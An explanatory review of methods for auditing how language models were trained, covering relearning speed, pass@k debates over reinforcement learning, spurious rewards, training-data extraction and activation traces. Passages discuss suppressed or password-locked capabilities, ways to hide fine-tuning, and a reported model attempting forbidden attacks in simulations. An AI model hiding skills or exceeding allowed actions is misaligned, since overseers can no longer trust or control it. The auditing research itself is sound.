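No fixed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching, so EDL is most useful for comparing models or tasks. Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning, and it needs more work before researchers can apply it to reinforcement learning.

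### Relearning speed and control models

Relearning speed is easier to measure. The tester trains the model on the missing skill and counts the steps it needs. A capable model can learn some new skills quickly, so the tester also has to give the same training to a control model that never had the skill and compare the counts.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 34 million parameters on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They then trained it on English alone for 100,000 steps. The model largely stopped producing French well before step 100 of the English-only training.

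To find out how much French was left, the team took copies of the model after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps of English-only training. They trained each copy on mixed English and French text for 10,000 steps and measured how well it predicted French sentences. They gave the same training to three other models:

- The original bilingual model, which showed the level that the copies had to regain.
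- A model pretrained only on English, which had no French to recover.
- A model with random weights, which knew neither language.

The copy from step 100 returned to the bilingual model's level almost immediately. The copies from step 1,000 onward took much longer, nearly as long as the model that had never learned French. So a model that has stopped writing French may still have almost all of its ability or very little. The same test with the languages swapped gave similar results.

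The English-only control learned French from less data than the randomly initialized model, because English and French have a similar structure. If the team had compared the copies only with the randomly initialized model, they could have mistaken the benefit of knowing English for leftover French.

EDL has the same weakness, since a model may need few bits to learn a skill that resembles one it already has. The best control would match the tested model in everything except the skill in question. Outsiders rarely have one for a released model, because they would have to repeat its pretraining without the relevant material. They can use a different model of similar ability, but the two may learn at different speeds for other reasons. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* make an unusually good comparison because they differed mainly in their training data.

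### Why the length of suppression matters

Luo and colleagues used an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules to study the cause of the delayed loss. They fine-tuned a model on text that used only half the rules. The model soon stopped using the others but remained able to understand them in text for much longer.

They attribute the delay to how the weights move. The new text consistently pushes the weights toward avoiding the missing rules, and these pushes add up. Random differences between batches of text damage the model's understanding of the rules, but they push the weights in varying directions and partly cancel out. After t steps at learning rate η, consistent pushes move a weight by about ηt, while random ones move it by about η√t. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes the model stop using the rules about three times as soon but lose its understanding of them about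 nine times as soon, so the number of steps alone isn't enough to tell how much of a skill has survived.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that a skill is gone either. In the grammar experiment, the model began taking longer to relearn the missing rules while its internal responses to them were still almost intact. Continued fine-tuning had made the rules less and less probable, and retraining had to reverse that before the model would use them again.

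A model starting from random weights learned the simplest rules in very few steps, and the fine-tuned model was always slower. For the three higher levels, a model that had only recently stopped using the rules relearned them much faster than a new model could learn them. After the longest fine-tuning, this advantage remained only at the highest level. These relearning times come from a single run, so their exact values are uncertain.

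The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to avoid certain ways of formatting code. They found a similar delay between the change in behavior and the loss of the underlying knowledge, but only in some cases.

### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Reinforcement learning has improved models' math and programming a great deal, and researchers disagree about whether it adds new skills or makes old ones more reliable. The dispute concerns training in which a program checks each answer, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

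pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Averaged over many problems, pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k with a large k measures how many of the problems it can solve at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on math, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed many. The original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training works within the limits of the original model, whereas distillation can add new reasoning patterns from a teacher model.

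An invented test with two problems shows how the trained model can be ahead on one measure and behind on the other:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on the first problem, but the model lost its occasional success on the second.

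*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder version of this in Qwen3 14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. These averages don't prove that, because a model that learned to solve ten new problems and lost the ability to solve twelve others would also show a decline.

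Some evidence also comes from inside models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved results by changing the probabilities of the final output, without changing how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

### The case for new skills

A model's overall pass@256 can decline during training even when the model becomes able to solve some problems it previously failed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them throughout training. A meaningful share became solvable, both among problems similar to the training data and on a separate benchmark. But as training continued, the model failed more of the problems it could once solve, which the study attributes to overtraining.

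Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model was unable to solve a problem, though. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. If it then makes another 256 attempts without any training, it has a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once. Some of the newly solved problems could therefore be luck, so a fair test compares the trained model's results with a second set of attempts by the original model.

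Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence that training can extend what a model can do, because it compares the trained and original models on whole benchmarks rather than only on problems the original model had failed. When the researchers limited training to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's level.

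The result may also depend on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining, with and without first fine-tuning them on worked solutions. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but had little or even a negative effect on pass@k for larger k. Without fine-tuning, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The researchers suggest that the solutions had already taught the model what it would otherwise have discovered during reinforcement learning.

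Pass@32 can rise without the model learning a new skill. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, pass@32 rises from 3% to 81%, even though the model could occasionally solve the problem before training. Ruling out that the model already had the skill would require tests with a much larger k.

Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward, and a model may produce none when a skill is entirely new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its original abilities. Success on easier problems may let the model solve harder ones that it could not solve at the start.

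*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes separating three effects of training: keeping rare correct answers, making common ones more reliable and discovering new ones. It recommends reporting which problems the original model could solve and the trained model can't. In its experiments, a method designed to keep such problems solvable did better mainly because it lost fewer of them. The overall improvement in pass@1 did not show this.

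### How many successes count as having a skill?

Part of the disagreement is about where to draw the line between recovering a skill and teaching one. A language model normally gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would produce a correct solution to almost anything. Saying that the original model "could already do it" means little if a correct solution would take a billion attempts. A model that goes from one success in 1,000 attempts to nine in ten has become far more useful, whether or not the skill counts as new.

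Lucky guesses make it harder to tell whether a model has recovered an old skill or learned a new one. Answers in the AIME math competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 guesses have a 99% chance. A high pass@k is therefore better evidence of a skill when the answer is hard to guess, as with a working program or a complete proof, or when someone checks the reasoning.

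Before any fine-tuning, a tester can have a restricted model attempt a task many times. If a few attempts succeed and the model could hardly have guessed the answer, it already has at least part of the skill, and reinforcement learning can make that skill more reliable. If every attempt fails, the model may still have the skill, as did the password-locked models that almost never solved math problems without the password.

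## What does a recovered skill prove about how the model was trained?

A recovered skill shows that the model had the skill or was close to having it, but not where the skill came from. The developer may have trained the model for it, or the skill may have come from the model's general ability. Quick recovery is good evidence of deliberate training only if a model without that training would probably have taken much longer to reach the same skill.

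### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a model that suggests code and says it never trained the model to carry out whole projects by itself. An auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the company did train it that way and then suppressed the skill. To check, the auditor fine-tunes the model on a few examples of finished projects and watches how quickly the skill appears.

Say that the skill would appear quickly in 90% of models with such hidden training. It would also appear quickly in 30% of models without it, since a strong coding model may need only a few examples to manage a project. If the test succeeds, the probability of hidden training becomes

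(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

The auditor should now be more suspicious, but an innocent explanation is still three times as likely as a guilty one.

A control model can strengthen the evidence. Suppose the auditor also tests a model that codes equally well but certainly never had the hidden training, and it learns slowly from the same examples. General coding ability then becomes a much weaker explanation for the first model's success. If the comparison cuts the estimated chance of success without hidden training from 30% to 3%, the same success raises the probability of hidden training to 77%.

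| Situation | Quick recovery if there was hidden training | Quick recovery if there was none | Result of the test | Probability of hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control model | 0.9 | 0.3 | Quick | 25% |
| With a control model | 0.9 | 0.03 | Quick | 77% |
| No control model | 0.9 | 0.3 | Not quick | 1.6% |
| No control model, and the company made the skill hard to recover | 0.4 | 0.3 | Not quick | 8.7% |

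The last two rows show why a failed test is hard to interpret. It removes almost all of the auditor's suspicion if the company made no effort to hide the skill, but barely any if the company used something like circuit breaking.

Real auditors don't know these percentages and have to estimate them from many models whose training they do know. If ten models without the training all learn slowly, the true share of quick learners could still be 26%, because at that rate all ten would be slow about 5% of the time. Showing by the same standard that the share is no more than 3% takes about 100 models, all of them slow.

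Repeating the test also adds less evidence than it seems to. Two independent successes would raise the probability from 10% to 50%, but if general ability caused the first success, it will probably cause the second too.

### What random rewards showed about Qwen

Several experiments have revealed something about how a real model was trained. In the best-known example, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025, *Spurious Rewards*) used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, but gave each answer a 50% chance of a reward whether or not it was right. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

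Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of Qwen's improvement had to come from something already in the model. The same training did little to improve Meta's Llama 3 models and the open model OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse.

One explanation is a habit that Qwen2.5-Math picked up in pretraining. The model often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run it. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

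But the habit of using code can't account for the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9%, only 11.5 points above its starting score. So the answers must also have become more accurate.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far each round of training can change the probability of a token. Clipping can favor tokens the model already tends to choose. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20%, the rule pushes back when the probability falls below 0.68 or rises above 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, the rule can only push this token up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the rule can push it either way.

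That example comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who thought Qwen was mostly retrieving memorized answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problem word for word in a set published in May 2025, after Qwen's release.

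Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random ones gave no reliable improvement. They also found that part of the original gain was due to Qwen's low starting score, which resulted from the test wrapping each question in a chat format that the model wasn't used to.

A third explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, attributes this view to work that also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. The review describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

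The 21.4-point gain alone doesn't show whether Alibaba trained Qwen extensively in mathematical reasoning, trained it on the test questions, or did both. The half-finished problems give much better evidence, because a model that had never seen a problem would seldom complete it word for word.

### The same test on a model with a known past

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tried random rewards on OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published copies of it from throughout its training. OLMo first learned mainly from web text, then from selected high-quality and task-focused data in a shorter stage called mid-training. The team used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorized questions couldn't explain the results.

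A copy of the model saved early in the first stage of training barely improved with either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of that stage gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

The later copy also started with better answers, which might have explained its larger gain. To check, the team trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later copy still gained more. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. When they came from the later copy, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Mid-training had therefore changed how the model responded to further training, as well as the answers it gave.

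Scores before training predicted this difference poorly. Two copies of OLMo both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

However, the method is too erratic to test how a model was trained. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. It exceeded 10 points in only three, so an auditor who treated a 10-point gain as the sign of mid-training would have missed the other nine. This variability may also explain why Wu and colleagues found random rewards unreliable on fresh arithmetic, although they used a different model and different problems.

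### Training examples that a model can recite

A model sometimes repeats its training examples, which is more direct evidence of how it was trained than a recovered skill is. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the formatting that comes before a user's message and let them write the message themselves. Developers usually introduce this formatting in post-training, so prompting a model with it tends to produce text like the post-training examples.

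One of the models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, had learned math through reinforcement learning. Among 100,000 samples, the team found questions copied word for word from the model's training set, including one about dividing polynomials. This was surprising because reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers and doesn't directly train it to reproduce the questions.

The team also compared the model with its base model, Qwen2.5 7B. Reinforcement learning had made many of the training questions more probable, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A model can also learn a question during pretraining, but if the question's probability rises between the two versions, the later training is the more likely source.

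A model can reproduce training data without copying it exactly. One OLMo 2 sample repeated a training problem and its solution but changed four of the five answer choices. The two texts were only about 70% similar by a standard character comparison, but almost identical by a comparison of meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters would have missed at least 90% of the examples they extracted.

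They could confirm all this because the developers had published the training data. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct also produced plausible training examples, such as a user's question about a Python error. Its post-training data isn't public, so an outsider can't tell whether these examples are real or invented in the same style.

Recitation doesn't always identify who did the training either. If a model repeats its training examples, another model trained on its outputs may learn them too. A company could therefore release a model that recites tasks from the first model's training, even though the company never used those tasks itself.

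### Traces inside the model

Fine-tuning can also leave traces in the numbers that pass through a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for them as follows:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's internal numbers, h_original, from the fine-tuned model's, h_tuned, and averaged the differences:

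   δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original).

3. They translated δ into the words it most resembled, and also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's internal numbers while the model wrote.

In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty". When the team amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

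The team then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. The agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases, using five questions per model. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The first agent gave a detailed and mostly correct description in only 30% of cases.

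These models were all trained for one narrow purpose, such as giving bad medical advice or treating false claims about baking as true. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no visible trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces, and when that text made up half the mix, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning.

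A developer could hide narrow training this way, though some models would learn somewhat less well. It might also hide the training unintentionally, because companies often train on a mixture of tasks anyway. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that the training never happened.

### A matched control for private facts

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest real example of the worked calculation. They taught models the email addresses of people in the Enron archive, a public collection of a failed company's emails. They then trained the models on Wikipedia articles until the models recalled fewer of the addresses.

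One of the models, GPT-2 Medium, could still give 42 of 100 addresses. After fine-tuning on a selection of its own guesses, it gave 63 on average. The team then attached the add-ons trained during fine-tuning to a matched model trained without those 100 addresses. That model gave 13 with or without the add-ons, probably because people can often guess a work address from a name.

These figures can replace the invented ones. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model learned a particular address in training. If it gives the right address after this fine-tuning, the probability rises to

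(0.10 × 0.63) / (0.10 × 0.63 + 0.90 × 0.13) = 35%.

One correct address is weak evidence because the control model gets some right too. Getting 63 of 100 right when the control gets 13 is much stronger evidence. But the auditor would need a matched model to know that 13 was the right baseline, and Li and colleagues had one only because they had built it.

Recovery also depended on how the model had lost the addresses. After deliberate unlearning, the same kind of fine-tuning raised recall only from 71.0% to 71.3% in one test and left it at 32.0% in a stricter one. This supports the worked example's assumption that concealment can make a failed recovery much less informative. Recovery was also much weaker when the facts followed no pattern, as with random pairings of names and codes.

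### Testing a claim that a model is only a tool

The company in the worked example said that it had trained a tool for suggesting code rather than an agent that carries out projects. This could mean three different things:

- The company never rewarded the model for completing long tasks.
- Its training data contained no records of agents at work.
- The model can't complete long tasks by itself.

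Outsiders can test the third claim with a good scaffold and some fine-tuning. Those tests provide only indirect evidence about the first two.

No one appears to have published an experiment that gave a model the skill of working alone for hours, suppressed it, and then measured how much outsiders could restore. Recovery experiments mostly test single answers, such as a program, a math solution or an email address. The nearest evidence comes from Jang and colleagues' models, which resisted reinforcement learning on some AI research and biosecurity tasks. One demonstration may be enough to restore hidden programming ability, but that doesn't establish how many it would take to restore the ability to run a project.

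Long tasks are also unusually sensitive to general ability. If a task has n steps and the model completes each one correctly with probability p, its chance of finishing without a mistake is pⁿ. For 100 steps, the results are:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

This is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes. But it shows how a modest improvement in ordinary coding could look like a new skill. Fine-tuning that made each step slightly more reliable could have the same effect, even if the developer had never trained the model on long tasks.

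According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that hacking skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy rather than explicit training. Uneven skill, such as Opus 5's at finding and exploiting software flaws, may be better evidence that a model wasn't trained for the task than a high score is that it was.

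The 30% in the worked example therefore looks too low for a strong coding model, given its general ability. If 60% of such models would learn to manage projects quickly without any hidden training, success raises the auditor's estimate of the probability of hidden training only from 10% to 14%. If the company had also made the skill hard to recover, so that only 40% of models with hidden training would recover it quickly, success would lower the estimate to 7%, because quick learning would then be more common among models without hidden training.

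Other findings could tell the auditor more:

| What the auditor finds | How it could happen if the company is telling the truth |
|---|---|
| The model completes long tasks in an outside scaffold | It is good at coding, and the scaffold supplies the memory and repeated turns |
| It learns long tasks much faster than a similar model | The other model differs in some way besides its training on long tasks |
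| It recites long tasks with tool commands and scoring rules | The examples came from public data or from a teacher model |
| Its internal numbers point to training on agent tasks | The company trained it to use one tool, and the trace looks similar |

The third finding would be hard to explain innocently if the tasks the model recited named the company's own unreleased tools. Even then, a few examples would show only that the material was in the training data, not how much of the training used it or whether it gave the model the skill.

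### Who has the access these tests need

Most of these tests require more than a chat window or an API, and the strongest require something that usually only the developer has.

| Evidence | What the tester needs | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in a good scaffold | An API | Most customers, with the filters on |
| Speed of recovery or excess description length | Fine-tuning and a record of the model's error | Anyone with downloadable weights; some customers of fine-tuning services |
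| Comparison with a matched control | A similar model trained without the skill | The developer, or researchers who train their own models |
| Recited training examples | Control over the raw text the model receives, and the training data to check against | Users of fully open models such as OLMo 2 |
| Traces of fine-tuning | Weights from before and after | Users of models whose developers release both versions |
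| Training tasks and rewards | The developer's records | The developer and anyone it chooses to show |

Even open weights may not be enough to show how a model was trained. OpenAI never released the base model behind gpt-oss, so outsiders can't subtract its weights from those of the finished model. A license can also forbid a test. Chameleon's license, for example, appears to forbid restoring a disabled function.

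Government testers have better access to closed models than most outsiders do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported tests of three OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A configuration error affected the tests, but they still showed that the models could carry out a long attack without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours.

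With the safeguards off, AISI could measure the model's own skill, something Fable 5's outside evaluators could not do. But the results don't show why GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and its successors always succeeded. OpenAI may have trained the newer models on such attacks, or they may have crossed a threshold of general reliability. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. That test, also run with the filters off, measured the model's behavior but didn't identify what in its training caused it.

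Testers are also limited by time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, far less than the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice. Four days can be enough to show that a model has a skill, but finding out where the skill came from could require fine-tuning the model repeatedly and testing dozens of controls. AISI does have a broad basis for comparison, having studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

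Companies that sign the EU code also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release.

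These arrangements mainly help evaluators learn what a model can do and how dangerous it is. To check a claim that a company trained only a tool, an auditor would also want to see which tasks earned rewards, how long the model worked on them, and which models supplied its training examples. A company could share those records without releasing weights, but the auditor would still need a way to check that they were complete.
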